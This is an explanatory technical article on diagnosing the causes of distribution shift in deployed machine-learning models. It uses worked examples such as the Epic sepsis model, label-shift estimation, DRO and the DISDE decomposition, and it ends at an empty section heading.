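# Diagnosing the cause of a distribution shift to guide robust training and retraining after deployment

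## Kinds of distribution shift and the remedies for them

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. The model applies patterns from past examples to new cases, so its accuracy depends on how closely the new cases resemble the old ones. An unchanged model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new equipment, customers change their habits, or a software update alters how a database records the same fact. Engineers can respond in many ways, from leaving the model alone to rebuilding it, and the right choice may depend on what changed.

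### A hospital risk score in four steps

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many hospitals use software that warns staff of it early. In 2018 the medical-records company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of patient data, converted into a probability) that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Its later history follows four steps common to deployed models: detecting a change, diagnosing its cause, choosing a remedy and checking the result.

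In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses there reported too many sepsis alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alert counts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

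The cause was less clear. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the spurious alerts to changes in patients' demographic characteristics, and add that the shift altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis. These are different explanations, one about which patients arrived and the other about what a fever indicated. Wong and colleagues raise another possibility, that more patients needed an alert because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average. Their study did not measure the model's accuracy, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

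Michigan's immediate remedy was to pause the alerts. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a different algorithm and lets each hospital fine-tune the model on its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. But at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis. Because Epic changed the algorithm, the predictors and the training data together, the improvement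 does not show which fault in the old version mattered most, or whether the pandemic's shift was among them.

### Statistical causes: which part of the distribution moved

Let X stand for a model's inputs, such as temperature and age, and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as sepsis. The source distribution P describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs in the training data. The target distribution Q describes the same thing for the data in use. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting either distribution into factors:

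$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

The joint distribution of inputs and outcomes can be split into two factors in two ways. The first split separates how common each input is from how likely each outcome is given that input. The second separates how common each outcome is from how likely each input is given that outcome. In each standard kind of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same split stays fixed.

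In a covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. *DC-Check* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a model that screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. Its developers trained it on sharp images, but a clinic uses it on blurrier ones.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Influenza becomes more common in winter, but a patient with influenza has about the same symptoms in January as in June.

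In a concept shift, which some papers call a Y|X-shift, P(Y|X) changes. For example, a shop's model of customer spending fails if a pandemic leads customers with the same age, income and purchase history to spend differently.

These categories overlap. Suppose that 4% of patients have a disease, and that a symptom appears in 60% of those who have it and 10% of those who do not. A patient with the symptom has a 20% chance of having the disease. If the disease becomes twice as common and the symptom rates stay the same, that chance rises to about 34%. This is a label shift, but it also changes P(Y|X). Correcting for it requires only the new frequency of each outcome, whereas an arbitrary change in P(Y|X) has no such short description. For this reason, authors usually reserve the term "concept shift" for changes that new outcome frequencies cannot explain. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate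 Shift* (2022), however, restates a popular taxonomy in which concept shift also requires either P(X) or P(Y) to stay fixed.

The more natural way to split the joint distribution depends on whether inputs cause outcomes or outcomes cause inputs. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) contrasts lending, where a customer's behaviour determines whether the loan goes bad, with diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms. P(Y|X) can plausibly stay stable while the population changes in cases like lending, whereas a stable P(X|Y) is the more plausible assumption in cases like diagnosis.

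A covariate shift can harm a model even though the true relation between inputs and outcomes is unchanged. *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that this does not apply to a model that already makes the best possible prediction for every input. Real models fit common inputs well and rare ones badly, so their average error grows when the rare inputs become common.

### Physical causes: what happened in the world or in the software

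The statistical cause of a shift is the factor that changed. The physical cause is the event that produced the change, such as a new scanner, a new billing policy, a software error or a hospital merger. Finlayson and colleagues sort such events in medicine into changes in technology, population and setting, and behaviour. The two kinds of cause do not match one to one. According to *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, a covariate shift may arise because staff measure a predictor differently or because a clinic now admits patients with a different severity of disease. Conversely, a single new rule on patient eligibility can change the inputs, how often the outcome occurs, and the relation between the two.

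A data fault is a physical cause in the pipeline that records or computes the inputs, rather than in the world. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. When users' recorded activity falls, the inputs can look the same under two different explanations. Users may really be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a faulty database operation may have failed to match users with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case they are as likely to stay as before.

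In simulations of both events, a standard correction for covariate shift was used to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when behaviour had changed, but by 0.16 when the database operation had failed. In the second case, simply assuming that performance had not changed gave a smaller error of 0.09. The correction treated active users with a false zero as if they were inactive.

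Choosing a remedy may therefore require both diagnoses. The statistical cause determines which mathematical correction is valid, while the physical cause determines whether somebody can undo the change, how long it is likely to last, and whether new records can be trusted. *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Its accuracy fell suddenly when the hospital switched data software, because the new product recorded identical measurements differently. Changing the format of the model's inputs solved the problem.

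In another of their cases, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold, effectively overnight, after a change in US billing codes, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. The fall in mortality suggests that doctors had begun to apply the label to milder cases, and so that P(X|Y) had changed along with P(Y). A statistician who looked only at outcome frequencies would miss this and see a label shift. A model retrained on the new labels would partly learn the billing policy.

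### A detected shift may be harmless

Because outcomes arrive late or not at all, most monitoring software compares recent inputs with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ. This comparison doesn't measure whether the model has become worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful if the model's expected loss, its average error over a distribution, is higher under current conditions than under normal conditions by more than a tolerable amount.

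The size of a shift in the inputs can be unrelated to its effect on a model's performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) ran an unchanged tumour classifier on tissue images from two hospitals whose scanners differed from those at the reference sites. On two common measures of distance, both hospitals' images were about 25 times further from the reference images than ordinary variation would produce. The AUROC fell by about 0.25 at one hospital but rose by 0.03 to 0.05 at the other, even though the second hospital's images were about twice as far from the reference as the first's on a third measure.

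Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They detected the arrival of COVID-19 in the images while the classifier's AUROC stayed level. That AUROC was an average over 14 conditions, and their other tests showed that scores for single conditions change more readily than averages. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that no patient group is worse off.

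The same pattern appears outside medicine. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) reports that an input-drift detector raised an alarm in 38% of time windows where a wireless model's error had grown substantially and in 31% of windows where it had barely changed. A monitor built to track the error itself raised alarms in 82% and 9% of these windows, respectively. False alarms are expensive if each one triggers retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) finds that policies that retrain after every detected shift do so far too often when retraining is costly.

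### The remedies

Doing nothing is the right response to a shift that is harmless or will soon pass. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) applies this idea through a rule that permits an intervention only when the data have drifted and the model's reliability has also fallen. Pausing the model, as Michigan did, stops the harm while people look for the cause, but it also removes whatever benefit the model gave.

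Repairing the data means correcting the pipeline, without changing the model, so that the inputs have the same meaning as they did in training. Engineers may revert a software change, restore a broken table or translate new codes into old ones.

Recalibration adjusts a model's output probabilities without changing its internal workings. If a model overstates every risk by half, a simple rescaling corrects it. For a label shift, an exact correction multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome by Q(Y)/P(Y), the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, and rescales the results to sum to one. Applying the same such adjustment to all patients cannot correct a two-outcome model that ranks them in the wrong order.

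Importance weighting retrains the model on the old data, weighting each example by the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the training data. If patients over 80 made up 10% of the training data and make up 30% of current admissions, each of them counts three times. Under a covariate shift, the weights require only unlabeled inputs from the target. The method cannot help with target inputs that have no similar examples in the source. Input weights also cannot correct a concept shift that leaves P(X) unchanged, because every weight then equals one and, as *Available Guardrails* (2026) notes, the ratios of input frequencies contain no corrective signal.

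Collecting new labels or features supplies information that the old data lack. New labels show how outcomes now depend on inputs, and they can cover types of cases missing from the training data. A new feature helps when an unrecorded factor has changed. If hospitals had recorded COVID-19 test results as an input, a model might have learned a different relationship between fever and outcomes for patients who tested positive.

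Retraining fits the model again on newer data, either from scratch or by fine-tuning, which continues training from the existing parameters. Targeted retraining changes only the data, features or parameters that a diagnosis identifies. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that updates triggered by detected drift improved predictions during the pandemic in a study of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Retraining also has risks, so *TRACE* (2026) separates the effect of the shift on a model's error from the effect of replacing the model. Engineers can then check the effect of replacement before they switch.

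Test-time adaptation updates a model in use from the unlabeled inputs it receives. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026), a constant error in one sensor reading stopped a simulated robot from walking. A version that kept adjusting itself to its sensor data recovered. Test-time adaptation is fast, but it cannot detect that the right answers have changed if the inputs look the same, because it has no labels.

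Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model for the worst-case distribution in a chosen set. It does not require knowing the target distribution exactly, but someone must decide which possible targets to include in the set.

### Three training objectives

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). Next to DRO, in the form that Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, implement, it looks like this:

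$$\text{ERM:}\;\; \min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) \qquad\qquad \text{DRO:}\;\; \min_{f}\; \sup_{R\,\in\,\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\ell\big(f(X),Y\big)\big]$$

Here f is the model, and "min" means a search for the model that makes the expression after it as small as possible. The training data consist of n examples, with inputs x_i and outcomes y_i. The loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. ERM averages it over the examples, all with equal weight. In DRO, 𝔼_R is the average loss when cases follow a distribution R, and "sup" selects the R with the highest average loss. The candidates for R form the ambiguity set:

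$$\mathcal{U}_\varepsilon=\{R : d(R,\hat P_n)\le \varepsilon\}$$

The set used in distributionally robust optimization (DRO) contains every distribution whose distance d from the training data's empirical distribution, P̂_n, is at most the radius ε. At a radius of zero, the set contains only P̂_n, and DRO becomes empirical risk minimization (ERM). *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a small radius may leave the true target distribution outside the set and a large one makes the model more conservative.

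Importance weighting keeps the average from ERM and adds a weight to each example. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, write it in this form:

$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big), \qquad w_i=\frac{Q(x_i,y_i)}{P(x_i,y_i)}$$

Under a covariate shift the weight reduces to Q(x_i)/P(x_i), and under a label shift to Q(y_i)/P(y_i).

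ERM and DRO can select different models from the same data. Suppose that 90% of the training patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. One model has a loss of 0.10 on A and 0.60 on B, and another has 0.20 on A and 0.25 on B. ERM selects the first, whose average loss is 0.15 against 0.205. DRO over all possible mixtures of the groups, called group DRO, selects the second, because its worst-case loss is 0.25 rather than 0.60. The second model has the lower average loss after deployment only if group B makes up more than about 22% of the target population. An engineer who knew the new share could use importance weighting to pick the better model in either case. DRO is most useful when that share is unknown or the estimate is unreliable, so its results depend heavily on how a diagnosis shapes the ambiguity set.

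### Robust training before and after a shift

In most work on DRO, developers train a robust model once, before deployment, as a precaution against shifts they have not yet seen. Robust training at deployment time is the narrower case in which engineers retrain a model already in use with a robust objective because monitoring has found a distribution shift. They then have evidence that was not available before deployment, such as the date of the change, unlabeled inputs from the target distribution and perhaps a few labels.

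*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* compares the two situations, though its methods are not limited to DRO. Its ordinary sepsis model, trained on intensive-care records from 2008 to 2010, did worse on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 without it. Some of the methods tested to reduce this decline used only past data. Others also used 1,500 unlabeled records from the later period, and a representative one of these missed about as many sepsis cases as an ordinary model trained on records from 2008 to 2016.

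The case for diagnosing a shift before responding to it rests on an assumption stated in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023): "Different distribution shifts require different solutions." The paper recommends reweighting or fine-tuning for small changes in the inputs, new data for inputs that the training set lacked, and worst-case training, new labels or new features for changes in P(Y|X). Part of this follows from the mathematics. For example, reweighting the inputs has no effect under a pure concept shift, because the input distribution is unchanged and the weights all equal one.

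The stronger, practical claim is that a diagnosis made from limited data leads to a better choice of remedy than a fixed habit, such as always retraining on recent data. Finlayson and colleagues list fourteen kinds of change in clinical data, from new scanners to new reimbursement rules, and include retraining among the suggested remedies for every one. If retraining worked equally well for all fourteen, a diagnosis would add little beyond the warning that something is wrong. The value of a diagnosis depends on how often retraining fails, costs too much or comes too late, and on whether the available evidence can identify those cases in advance.

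## What data can and cannot reveal about the cause of a shift

Engineers cannot always determine the cause of a shift from the data they have. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it always produce different distributions of the observed data. If two possible causes would produce the same distribution, the cause is not identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind does not help. Soon after deployment, engineers usually have labeled cases from the source distribution P but only unlabeled inputs from the target distribution Q.

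### Two explanations for the same data

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has a disease (Y=1) from whether they have one symptom (X=1). In the source, half the patients have the disease. The symptom appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. So 80% of patients with the symptom have the disease, compared with 20% of those without it, and the model predicts disease exactly when the symptom is present. After deployment, the share of patients with the symptom rises from 50% to 74%. Nobody yet knows which of the new patients have the disease.

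If this is a covariate shift, the risk is still 80% with the symptom and 20% without it. The disease rate is then

$$Q(Y=1)=0.74\times 0.8+0.26\times 0.2=0.644$$

and the model's rule is still the best one. If it is a label shift, the symptom still appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 20% of the others. The new disease rate q must satisfy 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.74, which gives q = 0.9. A patient without the symptom then has the disease with probability 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, or about 0.69, and the best rule is to predict disease for everyone.

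| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the symptom | 74% | 74% |
| Share of patients with the disease | 64.4% | 90% |
| Risk for a patient with the symptom | 80% | 97% |
| Risk for a patient without the symptom | 20% | 69% |
| Accuracy of the original rule | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of predicting disease for everyone | 64.4% | 90% |

The unlabeled data fit both columns perfectly. If an engineer corrects for a label shift when the truth is a covariate shift, the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 64.4%. If the engineer corrects for a covariate shift when the truth is a label shift, accuracy stays at 80%, although 90% was possible. Unlabeled data from a million more patients would make the estimate of the 74% more precise but would not show which column is correct.

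Mixtures of the two explanations also fit the data. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) studies shifts whose importance weight Q(x,y)/P(x,y) is a function of the inputs multiplied by a function of the outcome. Any such shift is equivalent to a label shift followed by a covariate shift, and the target inputs alone do not determine which such shift occurred. In the example, these shifts multiply the odds of disease by the same factor for patients with and without the symptom. A factor of 1 gives the covariate shift, and a factor of 9 gives the label shift. A factor of 3 gives a disease rate of 79% and a risk of 43% without the symptom. Varying the factor can produce any disease rate between 0% and 100%, and all of these rates fit the data.

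### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation is the task of building a model for the target from labeled source cases and unlabeled target inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions guarantee success. They considered covariate shift, similarity between the source and target input distributions, and the existence of a single model, of the kind under consideration, that predicts well in both. Earlier work had shown that the last two assumptions together are enough, even with ordinary training.

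The theorems prove that covariate shift cannot replace either similar source and target inputs or a model that works well on both. For any learning algorithm and any number of source and target cases, there is a problem that satisfies covariate shift and has similar inputs, yet the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of misclassifying at least half of the target cases. The same is true when covariate shift is combined with a shared good model instead of similar inputs.

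The proof of the first result places source inputs on the odd multiples of a tiny step along a line, and target inputs on the even multiples. The two distributions look almost the same over any stretch of the line. All source outcomes are 0, and the target outcomes are either all 1 or all 0. No input occurs in both distributions, so P(Y|X) never conflicts with Q(Y|X), and both cases count as covariate shifts. The algorithm receives identical data in both cases, so its two error rates add up to 100%.

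This construction is artificial, but the difficulty it illustrates is common. Two patients rarely have identical full medical records, so the claim that risk is unchanged for each record constrains very little. The claim is useful only with a further assumption, such as that similar records carry similar risks.

Two examples in the same paper show what this means for importance weighting. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the model must predict 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. With the paper's free parameter set to 0.1, source outcomes are 1 for inputs up to 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Ordinary training (ERM) puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the source, so it predicts 0 for every target case. Importance weighting counts only the source cases above 0.9, so it predicts 1 for every target case.

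Importance weighting is always right and ERM always wrong if the target outcomes follow the source relation, but the reverse is true if the outcomes above 0.9 have changed to 0. That change violates covariate shift, the assumption that justifies the weights. An engineer cannot detect the violation without target labels, because the source cases and the target inputs are identical in both situations.

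Under covariate shift with enough overlap, a model's average loss in the target can be determined from source labels and target inputs. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives conditions under which this holds even when some source labels are missing, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. P(Y|X) must be the same in source and target, and every kind of target input must also occur in the source. Among source cases with the same inputs, which outcomes get recorded must be random, and every kind of case must have some chance of having its outcome recorded. Analysts can use the inputs to partly check overlap, but not to check whether P(Y|X) stayed the same, which is the point on which the two columns of the table differ.

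### Estimating a label shift without labels

If engineers are willing to assume a label shift, unlabeled inputs become much more informative. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, estimate the new outcome frequencies from the predictions of an existing model. Their method needs the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction occurs together with each true outcome. Under a label shift, patients with a given disease look the same as before, so the model makes the same mistakes on them at the same rates. Writing ŷ for the model's prediction, this gives

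$$Q(\hat y=i)=\sum_{j}P(\hat y=i,\;y=j)\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{Q(y=j)}{P(y=j)}$$

The left side is the share of target cases that receive prediction i, which needs no labels. The probabilities on the right come from labeled source data. Only the weights w are unknown, and there are as many equations as weights. If C is the confusion matrix and μ lists the shares of each prediction in the target, the solution is

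$$\hat w=\hat C^{-1}\hat\mu$$

In the disease example, the equations are 0.74 = 0.4w₁ + 0.1w₀ and 0.26 = 0.1w₁ + 0.4w₀. The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, so the disease rate is 1.8 × 0.5, or 90%, as before.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every outcome in the target also occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible, which means that the equations have exactly one solution. With two outcomes, the matrix is invertible whenever the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates, even if the model is biased or badly calibrated. A model that flags 30% of each group provides no information about how many patients are sick.

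A weak model makes the estimate unstable. Lipton and colleagues give an upper bound on the squared error of the weights. The bound shrinks as the samples grow, but it is inversely proportional to the square of the confusion matrix's smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. If a model flags 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people, a sampling error of one percentage point in the share flagged shifts the estimated disease rate by 1.7 points. If it flags 55% and 45%, the same error shifts the estimate by 10 points.

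An appendix to the same paper gives a partial check of the assumption. If the label shift is real, source inputs reweighted by w should reproduce the whole distribution of target inputs, and a large mismatch is evidence against it. In the disease example, a label shift cannot push the share of patients with the symptom above 80%, so a share of 90% would rule one out. At 74%, the check cannot rule out a label shift, but passing it does not prove that one occurred. Unlabeled inputs cannot refute a covariate shift, which places no restriction on how the inputs change, as long as the source contains examples of all the target inputs.

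Lipton and colleagues recommend their correction as one of the first things to try even when label shift does not hold. This is risky because, in the example, the correction lowers accuracy by almost 16 points if the shift is actually a covariate shift.

### Sparse joint shift

Additional input variables can narrow down the possible causes. Suppose the records also include a blood test that is positive in 70% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, whether or not they have the symptom. In the source data, 40% of all tests are positive. If a label shift has raised the disease rate to 90%, then 64% of the new tests should be positive. If a covariate shift has changed only the frequency of the symptom, then 49% should be positive. Unlabeled test results can therefore distinguish between these two explanations, but they cannot rule out a covariate shift that changed the frequencies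 of both the symptom and the test result.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, turn this idea into a general assumption called sparse joint shift. The outcome and a small set I of features may change together in any way, while the other features keep their distribution once the outcome and the features in I are known:

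$$Q(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,\,y)=P(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,\,y)$$

If the set I contains only age, the disease rate may rise among older patients and fall among younger ones, but sick 70-year-olds have the same symptoms as before. Label shift is the special case in which I is empty. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) shows that the estimation amounts to a conditional version of the confusion-matrix method. In the example, the analyst solves the equations of Lipton and colleagues separately within each age group.

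Chen and colleagues prove that the target inputs determine the whole shift if the remaining features distinguish the outcomes well enough. For any fixed values of the features that might have shifted, the distributions of the remaining features under each outcome must be linearly independent, meaning that no outcome's distribution is a weighted combination of the others. This requires that few features shift, because another explanation may attribute the shift to a different set of features, and some features must lie outside both sets to tell the two explanations apart. If more than half the features can shift, there may be no features outside the two sets. With a single input, as in the original disease example, only a label shift meets the requirement.

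Chen and colleagues tested their method on a simulated shift in COVID-19 records. In the source data, 40% of tests were positive among both older and younger people. The simulation raised this share to 80% for older people and 50% for younger people, which changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. The new method correctly identified age as the shifted feature and estimated a change of 16.7 points. Assuming label shift gave an estimate of 26.3 points, and assuming covariate shift gave 1.6.

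The simulation satisfied the method's assumption by design. On real differences between US states and between years, the typical error of the method's two versions was 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the two older estimators. One version did slightly worse than the label-shift estimator on the insurance data. These tests measured how well the method predicts a change in accuracy, so they could not show whether it attributed the real shifts to the right features.

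Tasche identifies another limit on interpreting the selected features as a cause. A shift that is sparse in age is also sparse in age combined with any other feature, so only the smallest adequate set is informative. The outcome's new frequency also cannot be estimated when the shifted features already contain all the inputs' information about the outcome, because the remaining features then provide no information about that frequency. Tasche also finds inconsistencies in the original algorithms that could keep them from finding the best solution.

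### Labels show that a relation changed, but not why

Target labels would settle the original example quickly. Among 20 new patients without the symptom, about 4 should have the disease under covariate shift and about 14 under label shift. Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, use labels from both distributions to test separately for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y), P(Y|X) and the joint distribution. They measure each change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero only when two distributions are equal. The total change splits in two ways, matching the two factorizations of the joint distribution:

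$$\mathrm{KL}_{X,Y}=\mathrm{KL}_{X}+\mathrm{KL}_{Y\mid X}=\mathrm{KL}_{Y}+\mathrm{KL}_{X\mid Y}$$

The total for the label shift in the table is 0.37. It can be split into 0.12 for the inputs and 0.25 for P(Y|X), or into 0.37 for the outcome frequencies and 0 for P(X|Y). An analyst who computed only the first split would mistake the label shift for a concept shift.

The test for P(Y|X) is also the least reliable of the five. It compares the target labels with artificial labels drawn from an estimate of P(Y|X), and its false alarm rate can exceed the intended rate by up to the error in that estimate. A poorly fitted model can therefore be mistaken for a concept shift.

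Correctly finding that P(Y|X) has changed does not show why it changed. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) list three possible causes in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*. The mechanism that produces the outcome may have changed. A hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both inputs and outcome, may have become more or less common. Selection bias may also be the cause, meaning that a case's chance of entering the data depends on its inputs or outcome.

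Suppose the recorded disease rate among patients without the symptom has risen from 20% to 40%. A new strain that more often causes disease without the symptom could explain this. An unrecorded exposure could also explain it, if exposed patients have a 60% risk, the others have a 10% risk, and the exposed share of these patients rose from 20% to 60%. Or the true rate may still be 20%, but the clinic now records all of these patients who have the disease and only three in eight of those who don't. The table of symptoms and outcomes for these patients is the same in all three cases.

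Each cause calls for a different remedy. A new strain calls for retraining on new labels. If the cause is the hidden exposure, retraining works only until the exposure becomes rarer again, so recording the exposure as a feature would work for longer. If the cause is selective recording, the old model is still accurate for the patients it serves, and retraining on the new records would double its estimate of their risk. More labels from the same records would not distinguish these cases.

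A shift can also come from a change in how data are measured. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The inputs there have a different distribution, so engineers try importance weighting, but it helps little. The model fails because the two hospitals' monitors give different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to calibrate the measurements so that readings are comparable across the hospitals.

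Knowing the complete distributions before and after a change may not reveal what the change did to individual records. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) give the example of a fair coin that is altered and then comes up heads three times in four. The alteration could have turned half the tails into heads and left every head alone, or it could have turned every tail into a head and half the heads into tails. Both produce the same final frequencies. If a software error altered a database column in one of these ways, every recorded tail would be a true tail in the first case and a true head in the second, so recorded tails should be left alone in the first case and changed to heads in the second. Engineers could tell the two cases apart by running the same records through the old and new software and comparing the results record by record.

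### What other sources of information add

Target labels are the most direct addition, and they are sometimes necessary if we make no assumptions about the shift. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that return a set of plausible outcomes and must include the true one at a fixed rate for every class. It proves that if the shift is unrestricted, even unlimited unlabeled target inputs cannot determine how large these sets need to be. A method without target labels can guarantee the required rate only by making some sets larger than necessary.

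Their formula also shows how many labels a basic guarantee needs. With ten classes, a 90% inclusion rate and 95% confidence, the method needs at least 57 labeled target cases per class before it can do better than always including that class. Halving the permitted error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. If engineers label cases at random and a class makes up 1% of them, they need about 5,700 labels on average to find 57 cases of that class.

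Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, show which relationships have held as conditions varied. Butler and colleagues discuss a skin-cancer model trained on photographs in which doctors had marked suspicious areas. Marking habits differ between clinics, so the link between marks and cancer also varies, while the link between a lesion's appearance and cancer should hold. Distinguishing the stable link from the unstable one requires data from more than one clinic, and is possible only for kinds of change that have already occurred among those clinics.

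A causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others, can provide information about changes that do not appear in past data. In another of their cases, a model predicts severe dementia partly from whether a patient takes the drug donepezil. In a clinic that reserves the drug for advanced cases, a prescription suggests that severe dementia is near. If the graph includes an arrow from clinic policy to prescription, developers can see that a prescription will be a weaker sign where doctors prescribe earlier. But the graph is itself an assumption. Butler and colleagues caution that graphs of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, which matters for the many attribution methods that take the graph as given.

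Logs of system changes can provide dates and physical causes that the distributions don't contain. If P(Y|X) changed on the day a hospital replaced its monitors, a measurement problem is much more likely than a new disease mechanism, and staff can check for one by measuring the same patients with the old and new monitors.

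## Methods that divide a performance drop among its causes

With some labeled cases from the target distribution Q, engineers can measure how far a model's performance has dropped. Attribution methods then divide the drop among its possible causes. The simplest separate a change in the inputs from a change in P(Y|X). More detailed methods identify a single step in a causal graph or a single column of the data, but they rely on stronger assumptions.

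### DISDE: comparing outcomes on shared inputs

Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE), a method by Cai and colleagues, suits engineers who have enough target labels to evaluate a model but too few to train a new one. Let R_P(x) be the model's average loss on source cases with inputs x, and R_Q(x) its average loss on target cases with the same inputs. The model makes the same prediction for both groups, so any difference between the two losses comes from a change in the outcomes.

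This comparison is possible only for inputs that occur in both distributions. If the source contains no patients over 75, nobody can say whether the risk at that age has changed. DISDE therefore compares outcomes over a third distribution, S, which contains only shared inputs. If p and q are the densities of the inputs in source and target, the density of S is

$$s(x)\;\propto\;\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

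This is high where an input is common in both distributions and zero where either one lacks it. Other definitions of S would also work, and the paper reports that its conclusions are not very sensitive to the choice. The change in average loss then splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{inputs, source to shared}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{change in }P(Y\mid X)}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs, shared to target}}$$

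The intermediate quantities cancel, so the terms always add up to the total. Suppose that a model's error rate depends only on a patient's age:

| Age | Share of source | Share of target | Share of S | Error in source | Error in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 to 75 | 25% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| Over 75 | 0% | 50% | 0% | unknown | 50% |

The overall error rate rises from 15% to 37.5%. The first term is 3 percentage points, because S contains more of the middle group, where the model's error rate was already high. The second is 4 points, because errors in that group became more frequent. The third is 15.5 points and comes mainly from the patients over 75. Part of it could reflect a change in P(Y|X) at that age, but there is no way to tell from the data.

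Engineers cannot draw cases from S directly, so they reweight the cases they have. They train a domain classifier, a model that predicts from the inputs alone whether a case comes from the source or the target. If the training pool contains equal numbers of source and target cases, the classifier's estimated probability π(x) that a case comes from the target approximates q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)). Each source case then gets the weight π(x) and each target case the weight 1 − π(x). In the example, π is 0.25 for patients under 50, 0.5 for the middle group and 1 for patients over 75, so target patients over 75 get zero weight. Another formula adjusts the weights when the pool is unbalanced.

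Cai and colleagues recommend reweighting for the first term, new labels or features for the second, and data on the missing kinds of cases for the third.

### Tests of DISDE on employment data and satellite images

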